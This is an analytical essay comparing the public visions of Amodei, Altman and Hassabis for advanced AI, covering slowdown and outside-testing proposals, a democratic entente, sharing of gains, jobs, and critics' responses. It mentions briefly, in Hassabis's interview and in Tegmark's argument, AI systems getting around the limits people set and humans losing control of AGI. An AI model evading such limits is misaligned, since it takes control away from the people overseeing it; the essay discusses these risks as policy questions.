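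These figures come from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty, but the ranking is easier to trust than the numbers. A delayed run holds up one AI model once, whereas the delays from a waiting period add up because it applies to every model in the chain. Amodei wants the law to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Lifland expects this would push back the same two milestones, the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five.

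Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether Anthropic gave up anything by delaying. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had simply finished one round of pretraining and moved on to the next stage. Under Amodei's September plan, outside evaluators could check, because they would have roughly the same access as employees, including to training. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators.

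### Altman's two steps and Hassabis's referee

In "The Gentle Singularity", Altman proposes first solving alignment, so that AI reliably works towards what people collectively want in the long term. His example of failure is the social media feed, which is very good at keeping people scrolling, at the expense of what they want from life. The second step is to make superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in any person, company or country. Altman trusts society to learn from its mistakes and adapt.

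The plan includes no test for when the first step is complete, although the rest of the plan depends on it. The second step also raises Amodei's worry about small groups. A perfectly obedient AI is still dangerous if its user wants a biological weapon, and cheap access lets more people use it. Altman says users should have a lot of freedom within "broad bounds" that society decides on. Preventing misuse would depend mostly on those bounds, but he leaves them for a later public conversation.

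Altman has become more cautious in practice. In August 2026, OpenAI said it would slow the development of its newest model over cybersecurity concerns (Berkowitz, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, 2026). When Amodei called for a slower pace in September, Altman agreed the same day and promised access for outside evaluators. He also ruled out taking OpenAI public in 2026, because the company had too much safety work to do (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). He accepted that this shift would have a downside, but thought it was worth it to keep confidence in American AI companies (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development*, 2026).

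Hassabis told Steven Levy in a 2025 *Wired* interview that he had two main worries: bad actors using AGI to cause harm, and AI systems getting around the limits people set for them. He wanted regulation that could change quickly as research advanced. He thought it also had to be international, which he considered harder to achieve.

Hassabis's most detailed proposal, a July 2026 post titled "A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age", starts with the United States. ChinaTechNews.com's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Wants A New AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a body of technical experts, funded by the industry and overseen by the US government, that would examine the most advanced models before release. Constantin's *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (2026) reports that the proposed body is based on FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers under a similar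 arrangement, and that it could also slow the industry down if necessary.

Industry money would help such a body hire people who understand the models, and the body could probably rewrite its tests faster than a legislature could. But it would rely on the companies it was supposed to restrain, so its effectiveness would depend heavily on how closely the government supervised it. Amodei leaves open whether a public agency or licensed private testers would test the models, but he wants the government to have the power to block a release. Hassabis endorsed the direction of Amodei's September essay but said the details needed work. The three men now agree on outside scrutiny and a slower pace, which none of them had made central to his optimistic case.

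### Power between states

Amodei sees no strong reason to think that AI will favour democracy as he expects it to favour health. Better propaganda and surveillance help autocrats, and he calls the triumph of liberal democracy "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely". In 2024 he proposed an entente strategy, in which a coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, build AI quickly and keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use its lead to gain military superiority and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that backed it. As more countries joined, the holdouts would eventually be better off giving up the contest.

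If this worked, Amodei thought it could lead to an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed and liberal democracy seemed to have won for good. His June 2026 version adds conditions for members, who would coordinate safety rules and medical approvals, defend one another, and refuse to use AI for repression. He cares so much about the lead because he thinks a country three years behind in AI could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War.

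That comparison also shows why the strategy could backfire. A government that believes it will face such an army has a strong reason to speed up its own work, steal the technology or act before the coalition pulls ahead. Amodei relies on the offer of shared benefits to change its mind, but a government that the coalition is trying to outmatch would have to believe the offer.

Amodei's call to slow down makes the strategy harder still. He writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, since otherwise Chinese projects would overtake them. In September he said that researchers could make good use of an extra year or two, but in November he put the lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Slowing down by the whole lead would therefore usually give researchers a year at most. Any further time would have to come from a longer lead, which he hopes to get through tighter controls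 on chips, or from an agreement with China.

According to Parekh's summary, Amodei considers four levels of agreement. He thinks a joint ban on using AI for biological weapons looks feasible. He thinks shared testing before release would be hard to enforce, and a speed limit on self-improving AI, modelled on the Cold War arms treaties, is barely possible. He considers a full pause unlikely any time soon. Lifland's group thinks the risk cannot become very small without many years of slowdown, so it would pause first and try to negotiate a deal. Both positions depend on how long alignment will take, and nobody has a reliable estimate.

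Altman also fears autocracy but proposes a different response. In "Three Observations" he warned that authoritarian governments might use AI to control their people through mass surveillance, and he presented more power for individuals as the alternative. None of his three essays proposes a coalition. Personal access to AI would do little to protect a country from a better-armed neighbour, but it does address a danger inside democracies that the entente strategy does not. Amodei has since addressed that danger too, proposing in June that anyone facing legal or regulatory action should have access to AI at least as capable as the government's.

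Hassabis puts more weight on cooperation. He told Levy that countries needed to agree on at least some basic principles for building and using these systems. Such an agreement would avoid the provocation in Amodei's plan, but Hassabis did not say what should happen if a major power refused to join or cheated.

### Who would get the benefits

Amodei is less confident about reducing poverty than about inventing cures, because corruption and weak institutions are harder to fix with intelligence than problems in biology. He would consider it a "terrible moral failure" if AI made rich countries richer but did little for poor ones. He is most hopeful about health, and guesses that about half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI, given a huge effort by governments, charities and companies.

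The figure of half is a guess, but it rests partly on specific mechanisms. Malaria is hard to eradicate partly because patients need treatment every time they catch it. A single-dose vaccine would avoid repeated visits, and altering the mosquitoes that carry the disease would not require reaching patients. A treatment that needs a hospital and a specialist would spread far more slowly, even if the drug were cheap.

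Amodei describes a "dream scenario" in which developing economies grow by 20% a year. Half of that growth would come from better economic decisions made with AI's help, matching the 10% a year that several East Asian economies sustained in the late twentieth century. The other half would come from new technology spreading on its own. He writes that this would raise sub-Saharan Africa's GDP per person from about $2,000 to China's current level in 5 to 10 years.

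China's output per person was about $13,000 in 2024. An economy growing by 20% a year would be about 2.5 times as large after five years and about 6.2 times as large after ten. But Amodei's 20% is growth in total output, and the population of sub-Saharan Africa is growing by about 2.5% a year, so output per person would grow by only about 17% a year.

| Growth of the economy | Population growth | Output per head after 5 years | After 10 years | Years to reach $13,000 |
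|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% a year | None | $5,000 | $12,400 | 10.3 |
| 20% a year | 2.5% a year | $4,400 | $9,700 | 11.9 |
| 10% a year | 2.5% a year | $2,800 | $4,100 | 26.5 |

The region would therefore come near China's level only at the end of his range, and only if its population stopped growing. With just one of his two sources of growth, catching up would take a generation. He also expects much of the rest of the developing world to pass today's American level of about $75,000. A country growing 20% a year would have to start above $12,000 a head, roughly China's current level, to do that in ten years. Even in the bottom row, though, incomes would double in a decade.

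Altman's main plan for sharing the gains is to make AI abundant. In "The Intelligence Age" he warned that without enough chips and energy, AI would become a scarce resource that countries fight over and that mostly rich people use. He therefore wants to build a lot of infrastructure to lower the price of AI. In "Three Observations" he admitted that technology does not produce equality by itself, and said he was open to giving everyone on Earth a "compute budget", an allowance of computing power to spend on AI.

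Cheaper AI helps anyone who already has a phone, electricity and something useful to ask for. A compute budget would also give people a claim on AI that does not depend on their income, but it would be a poor substitute for a wage. If the price of a given amount of AI fell tenfold a year, as Altman expects, an allowance worth $100 this year would be worth $10 next year. Its owner could do just as much with it, but selling it would cover less of the rent. Altman also expects land and luxury goods to become much more expensive, so people without other income could have plenty of AI and still struggle to afford a home.

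Hassabis expects abundance to change how people behave. Levy objected that Western societies are already extremely rich and do not share their wealth fairly, and that people know how to deal with climate change but lack the resolve. Hassabis agreed that people are bad at cooperating, partly because cooperation demands sacrifices, but said abundance would make life feel less like a zero-sum game, in which one side can gain only what another loses. If fusion made desalination cheap, for example, neighbours would have much less reason to fight over a river.

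Hassabis's reply works where the obstacle is cost. Cheap clean energy would make it easier to act on climate change because fewer people would have to give anything up. His reply works less well where there is already enough for everyone. The world grows enough food to feed all its people, but hundreds of millions go hungry because of poverty and war. Even with fusion, there would be a question of who owns the power plants and collects the profits, and Hassabis gave Levy no mechanism for sharing those profits.

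Amodei's later essays propose ways to share the gains. In "The Adolescence of Technology" he urged the winners of the AI boom to "give away both their wealth and their power", in a passage reprinted in the blog post *soup of numbers and operations*. Voluntary giving depends on the people with most to lose, so his June proposals matter more. They include a universal basic income, paid for by taxes on relevant companies or on capital gains, and capital accounts for everyone. He argues that if AI made growth fast and hard to stop, governments could redistribute more because they would have less reason to fear that higher taxes would slow the economy.

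### Work

Amodei expects people to keep their jobs for a while even after AI becomes very capable. He argues that if AI does 90% of a job, the person who does the other 10% becomes far more productive, and new work develops around that part. But if workers spend no time on AI's share, one person can do what ten did before, so employment holds steady only if demand for the work grows tenfold. If AI does 99% of the job, demand would have to grow a hundredfold.

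Amodei accepts that this argument will eventually fail. Once AI can do nearly everything well and cheaply enough, he writes, "our current economic setup will no longer make sense", and he suspects that a basic income would be only a small part of the answer. He worries less about people losing a sense of meaning, because they already enjoy games and sports even when others are much better at them.

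Altman is no closer to a solution. In "Three Observations" he wrote that AI could upset the balance of power between capital and labour and that governments might need to step in early. In March 2026 he said that nobody knows what to do about it. Most people live on wages, so if companies can buy the same work from a data centre, that income goes to whoever owns the machines, and cheaper goods only partly make up for the loss.

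The evidence so far points to a problem for young workers in occupations exposed to AI, rather than to widespread job losses. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, in *No Widespread Displacement* (August 2026), found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. In October 2026, the Banque de France reported in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but it found no discernible fall in total headcount.

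Both findings fit a pattern in which employers keep their staff and hire fewer beginners. AI may not be the only cause, since interest rates were also rising in late 2022 and technology companies were ending a hiring boom. But if the pattern is real, some of Amodei's June proposals are aimed at the wrong people. Wage insurance tops up the pay of workers who have to take a worse job, and tax incentives for retention reward employers for avoiding layoffs, so neither helps graduates who haven't been hired. His proposals for training grants and better job matching are more likely to help them, provided that employers still want beginners.

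## How the essays and statements were received

Some critics of Altman, Amodei and Hassabis argued that some of their claims were vague or wrong, or skipped a step in the reasoning. Readers can check these criticisms against the text and the evidence. Other critics pointed out that all three men work for companies that gain when people believe them. This is a good reason to check their claims carefully, but it doesn't show that the claims are false.

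### Altman's essays

Reviewers of "The Intelligence Age" mostly wanted more detail. In *Altman's hazy AI utopia*, Axios found plenty of enthusiasm but few specifics, and noted that Altman did not try to answer the fear that a superintelligent AI could turn against its makers. It also pointed out that steam power, electricity, cars and the internet changed the world without solving its stubborn problems in the way their promoters had predicted. This is a fair warning about promoters, but Altman's argument depends on AI being able to do research, which none of those inventions could do.

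Other critics were ruder. BGR told readers not to make fools of themselves by believing any of it, and the artist Ben Grosser removed most of the words from Altman's essay to leave a poem about wanting more (*“The Intelligence Age” as Redaction Poetry*).

One of the more careful objections, from the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, misreads Altman. The newsletter agreed with him that deep learning had worked and had improved predictably with scale, but objected to his phrase "to a shocking degree of precision" because people trick the latest models for fun. In Altman's sentence, which TechSpot quotes in full, the precision describes how regularly models improve with more computing power and data, so a model can fit his description and still make absurd mistakes.

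*“Unlimited genius” for all*, an article in The Decoder, preferred Amodei's broader treatment to "Three Observations" and called Altman's hopes for equality naive. It argued that giving everybody access to genius would not make society fair, because political and economic institutions often resist good ideas. The criticism is sound, but the comparison is too generous to Amodei. The article credits him with measures such as a basic income, but in 2024 he mentioned that only as one possibility among several and admitted that he had no clear answers about work. Barfield (2025) reported in *Startups and academics clash* that Altman's remark that AGI was coming into view also divided startups and academics.

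Altman's "The Gentle Singularity" drew the most thorough reply, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz titled *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*. Mowshowitz thanked Altman for sharing his thoughts and then criticized the essay passage by passage. Altman had written that people in the 2030s will still love their families and swim in lakes. Mowshowitz answered that people did such things in 1000 BCE, so Altman was predicting little more than that people will be alive. Altman also expects people to find new work, as they did after the Industrial Revolution. Mowshowitz thinks this precedent doesn't apply because earlier machines were tools, while a superintelligence could do the new jobs too. He gives the example of chess, where a person and a computer together could beat a computer alone for a while, but eventually the person no longer added anything.

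Mowshowitz also called Altman's plan contradictory, because an AI cannot serve both what people collectively want and the freedom of individual users when the two conflict. This looks more like a gap than a contradiction, since the limits Altman wants society to set could decide which comes first. But Mowshowitz saw a good reason for Altman not to name specific policies yet, since anyone who proposes a painful trade-off before it becomes unavoidable will be attacked for it.

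The economist Robin Hanson, whom Mowshowitz quotes, questioned Altman's evidence that AI is already speeding up research. If scientists were two or three times more productive, Hanson asked, wouldn't their wages have risen as much? Mowshowitz put the question to OpenAI's o3-pro. The model's answer was that pay depends on contracts and bargaining and can lag by years. That is reasonable, so flat wages do not refute Altman. But his evidence is still only scientists' estimates of their own productivity, which can easily be wrong.

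James Pethokoukis, who writes the pro-growth newsletter Faster, Please, was more sympathetic. In *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, he leaned towards the "gentle" part of the thesis because important technologies have usually taken a long time to raise productivity. He was less convinced by the dates, since he saw no sign of such rapid change in economic data, business adoption or financial markets. His reason for expecting a gentle change is also a reason to doubt Altman's timetable, because if AI spreads as slowly as electricity did, people will not be colonising space in 2036, though they will have time to adjust.

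By April 2026 the tone was harsher. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) likened many of Altman's statements to a teenager's first science-fiction novel and summed up "The Gentle Singularity" as a claim that AI is all upside. That summary is unfair, because Altman predicts in the essay that whole classes of jobs will disappear and calls for work on alignment. Ars Technica was fairer in mocking his faith that people get used to things, since, as Mowshowitz had pointed out, people cannot adapt to something that kills them or takes away what they need to live.

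### What specialists made of Amodei and Hassabis

Reviewers praised Amodei's essay for detail they found lacking in Altman's. Ralph Losey, who writes about AI and law, called it a breath of fresh air and described Amodei as an experienced scientist, "not a salesman like Sam Altman" (*Dario Amodei’s Vision*). In *Shield your eyes*, a guide to AI manifestos, Axios gave "The Intelligence Age" five out of five on a "utopia meter" and "Machines of Loving Grace" three. The lower score probably reflects Amodei's hedging and tone, since his promises, which include lifespans of 150 years, are hardly smaller than Altman's.

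The detail in "Machines of Loving Grace" also gave biologists specific claims to dispute. In *Levers for Biological Progress*, Niko McCarty welcomed the essay's vision but argued that many of biology's bottlenecks come from laboratory work rather than a shortage of intelligence. Biologists often cannot predict whether a plant gene will make a working protein in the bacterium *E. coli* without trying it. Copying a piece of DNA and putting it into cells, a step in most molecular biology, can take a week. The price of making DNA fell from about $20 a letter in 2000 to about 10 cents, but has not fallen since 2020. McCarty therefore wants faster experiments and better measurements first, partly because AI models need the data.

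McCarty and Amodei agree on most of these facts, but Amodei expects AI to invent the better tools, while McCarty thinks AI will need them before it can do much. One of McCarty's examples shows why this disagreement is hard to settle by argument. A laboratory in London spent six months finding out that a chemical leaking from a rubber gasket had ruined its experiment. A cleverer scientist might have suspected the gasket sooner, but only if a person or robot had noticed the oily film in the dish.

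Two years later, Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* raised similar objections to Amodei's forecast about medicine. The scientist Ruxandra Teslo argues there that making a drug more likely to work does not speed up the proof that it works. To learn how many patients are still in remission after five years, doctors have to wait five years. Amodei would reply that large effects show up quickly, and for some diseases they do. If a cancer kills most patients within a year, a cure would be obvious in about that time. The effect of a drug that prevents Alzheimer's would take much longer to see, because the healthy people who take it might not have fallen ill for decades anyway. An early marker of disease would shorten the wait, but researchers would need data from trials at today's speed to show that the marker was reliable.

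In posts that Transformer quotes, Amodei has since acknowledged that the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they had not yet delivered the benefits they promised.

Reviewers found less to criticize in Hassabis's interview with *Wired*. *Fortune*'s report led with his date for AGI, and the main challenge to his idea of abundance came from the interviewer, Levy, who doubted that rich societies would share it. But the biologists' objections apply to Hassabis too, because he treats AlphaFold as proof of what AI can do for science. Transformer argues that AlphaFold succeeded on one of biology's most tractable problems. Cancer meets Hassabis's own criteria for problems that suit AI much less well. It is more than 200 diseases, there is no comparable data bank, and measuring a cell's contents usually kills it, so researchers cannot watch the same cell change. Hassabis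 should therefore expect slower progress on disease than on proteins.

Economists said less about Amodei's essay in public, but at least one argued with him before he published it. Amodei doubted that AI could plan a whole economy, because an economy is too complex to manage from the centre. Erik Brynjolfsson, who read a draft, was more hopeful about AI and replied that companies such as Walmart and Uber were beginning to understand consumers better than any decentralised process could. Amodei put the reply in a footnote and kept his view.

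### The fight over the entente

In *The Hopium Wars*, published in October 2024, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark attacked the foreign policy proposed in "Machines of Loving Grace". He argued that a coalition of democracies racing to build AGI would start a "suicide race", which both sides lose if either one finishes, unlike an arms race, which leaves the winner better off than the loser. He believes both sides would lose because companies are closer to building AGI than to controlling it.

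Tegmark instead proposed "tool AI", which people can control and which helps with specific goals. Governments would approve it as they approve drugs and aircraft, and would keep AGI off the market until its makers could quantify the risk, as engine makers do for failures per hour of flight. He expected the United States and China to adopt such rules out of self-interest, without having to trust each other first. His example of tool AI was AlphaFold, whose development had just won a Nobel Prize and which is also Hassabis's model case. If tools like AlphaFold can deliver most of the cures, there is much less reason to hurry towards AGI, although the virtual biologist that Amodei has in mind might not count as a tool.

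A commenter on Tegmark's post identified the main disagreement as whether losing control of AI is a greater danger than permanent authoritarian rule. Someone who thinks alignment will probably work, and that dictators will probably win without a race, can reasonably support the entente, while someone who expects the opposite should oppose it. Tegmark argues at length that control is far off but says little about what would happen if China kept building AGI anyway. Amodei moved some way towards Tegmark's position in September 2026 by calling for a slower pace, though he still wanted democracies to stay ahead.

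### The charge of commercial motive

Reviewers often mentioned money when they wrote about Altman. Axios noted that he had a strong incentive to describe how valuable AI could become, since the funding round under way when "The Intelligence Age" appeared valued OpenAI at roughly $150 billion. TechSpot also suspected a link between the essay and the funding round. The Decoder read "Three Observations" as an attempt to calm investors after the Chinese company DeepSeek had shaken the stock market. Pethokoukis thought "The Gentle Singularity" was aimed at a worried public, at a time when a Pew survey found that only 17% of Americans viewed AI positively.

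The Algorithmic Bridge doubted the theory that Altman wrote his essay to attract investors. OpenAI was already asking investors for at least $250 million each and had more offers than it needed, so he is unlikely to have written it to rescue that round of funding. He could still have had a broader motive, since a company that plans to spend heavily for years needs investors, officials and future employees to keep believing in it. In *Shield your eyes*, Axios suggested that an industry in this position may have no choice but to promise paradise.

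Amodei tried to preempt criticism by warning against propaganda and grandiosity in his opening pages. Some readers on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, were unconvinced, though they did not accuse him of saying anything false. One complained that Anthropic had published a long, accessible account of AI's benefits but nothing comparable on the danger of human extinction, which would give the public a lopsided picture. The discussion also included evidence to the contrary: Amodei had told Congress in 2023 that the danger was serious and had signed a public statement about it.

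Being selective is a more serious charge than having something to sell, because a set of true statements can mislead a reader. Amodei could also address it, and did in 2026, more than a year after the complaint, with "The Adolescence of Technology". In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz described that essay as the follow-up to "Machines of Loving Grace", covering the dangers instead of the benefits.

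The leaders' forecasting record is another reason not to dismiss their views because of their commercial interests. Todd's review found their forecasts of AI progress more accurate than those of superforecasters, who had nothing to sell, though this is little evidence that their promises of cures and shared wealth will come true.

### Barkett's study of the two 2024 essays

Emilio Barkett of Columbia University thinks the investor theory is incomplete. In *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), he compares "The Intelligence Age" with "Machines of Loving Grace" and asks why the heads of two rival companies wrote such similar essays. He uses the concept of a "sociotechnical imaginary", a shared vision of a desirable future that institutions promote until it seems natural. Scholars first used the concept to study governments, and Barkett applies it to AI companies, which don't answer to voters.

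Barkett finds four moves in both essays:

- **Disclaiming the prophet's role while playing it.** Amodei criticises leaders who talk like prophets, then forecasts the end of most disease.
- **Presenting AGI as inevitable.** Altman makes the Intelligence Age the next in a line that runs from the Stone Age through the Agricultural and Industrial Ages. Amodei writes that AI would take humanity faster to where it "was already headed".
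- **Conceding risks without changing the conclusion.** Altman admits that the story will not be entirely positive, then says the upside is so large that people owe it to the future to deal with the risks.
- **Making the company seem indispensable.** Neither man advertises his company, but each describes a future that seems to need the AI it builds, and "we" can mean either humanity or the company.

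Barkett argues that such essays serve an interest the companies already have and also help create the role of trusted guide to humanity's future, which the companies then fill. If he is right, making companies disclose their interests would not be enough. He wants public forums where they must argue for those interests openly, on the same terms as everyone else.

His point about inevitability is the best supported. Amodei writes that the basic development of AI "seems inevitable". The passage about where humanity was headed is weaker evidence, because Amodei hedges it as a "statistical tendency".

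The point about risks fits Altman better than Amodei. Barkett's test is whether a concession narrows the claims that follow it, and several of Amodei's do. He forecasts a tenfold speedup in biology rather than a hundredfold one because experiments are slow. He expects only about half of the health benefits to reach the poorest countries within his 5-to-10-year timeframe. He also writes that the triumph of liberal democracy is "perhaps not even likely", which is hard to call an empty concession. Barkett says the essay makes democracy's victory permanent, but Amodei says only that his strategy "could optimistically lead" there. Barkett also says Amodei's speedups range from tenfold to a thousandfold, but the highest figure Amodei considers works out to 100 to 200 times.

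Barkett says Altman acknowledged risk only once, but Altman did so at least one other time, in a warning about wars over scarce AI that Axios quotes. That warning supports Barkett's argument, because Altman's remedy is more chips and energy, which OpenAI needs anyway.

The evidence that Amodei was trying to make Anthropic look indispensable is mixed. Barkett says Anthropic appears twice in Amodei's essay, but Amodei names it three times in the main text and again in the acknowledgements. Barkett's claim that neither essay mentions competitors matters more. Amodei never discusses Google DeepMind as a rival, but he calls its AlphaFold and AlphaProteo perhaps the most powerful examples of AI transforming biology. This praise is some evidence that he wasn't trying to make his own company look indispensable.

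A larger problem is that Barkett examines only two texts and does not compare them with the work of writers who do not run AI companies. Tegmark had no AI company to promote, yet he too promised stunning benefits and said that safety standards could manage the risks of tool AI. The pattern may come partly from how people write when they want to persuade others to embrace a future, rather than from the position of the two companies.

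Barkett also acknowledges that he has no evidence about how readers responded. He argues that essays like these make other futures harder to imagine, but Tegmark proposed an alternative future the same month Amodei's essay appeared. Tegmark is not a typical reader, though, and people who know less about AI may find it harder to picture one.

One of Barkett's criticisms is that Amodei's essay presents people in poor countries as beneficiaries, though they had no say in what it promises them. Amodei wanted a group of experts in fields such as biology, economics and international relations to write a better version. He could begin to answer Barkett by inviting people from poor countries to join that group.
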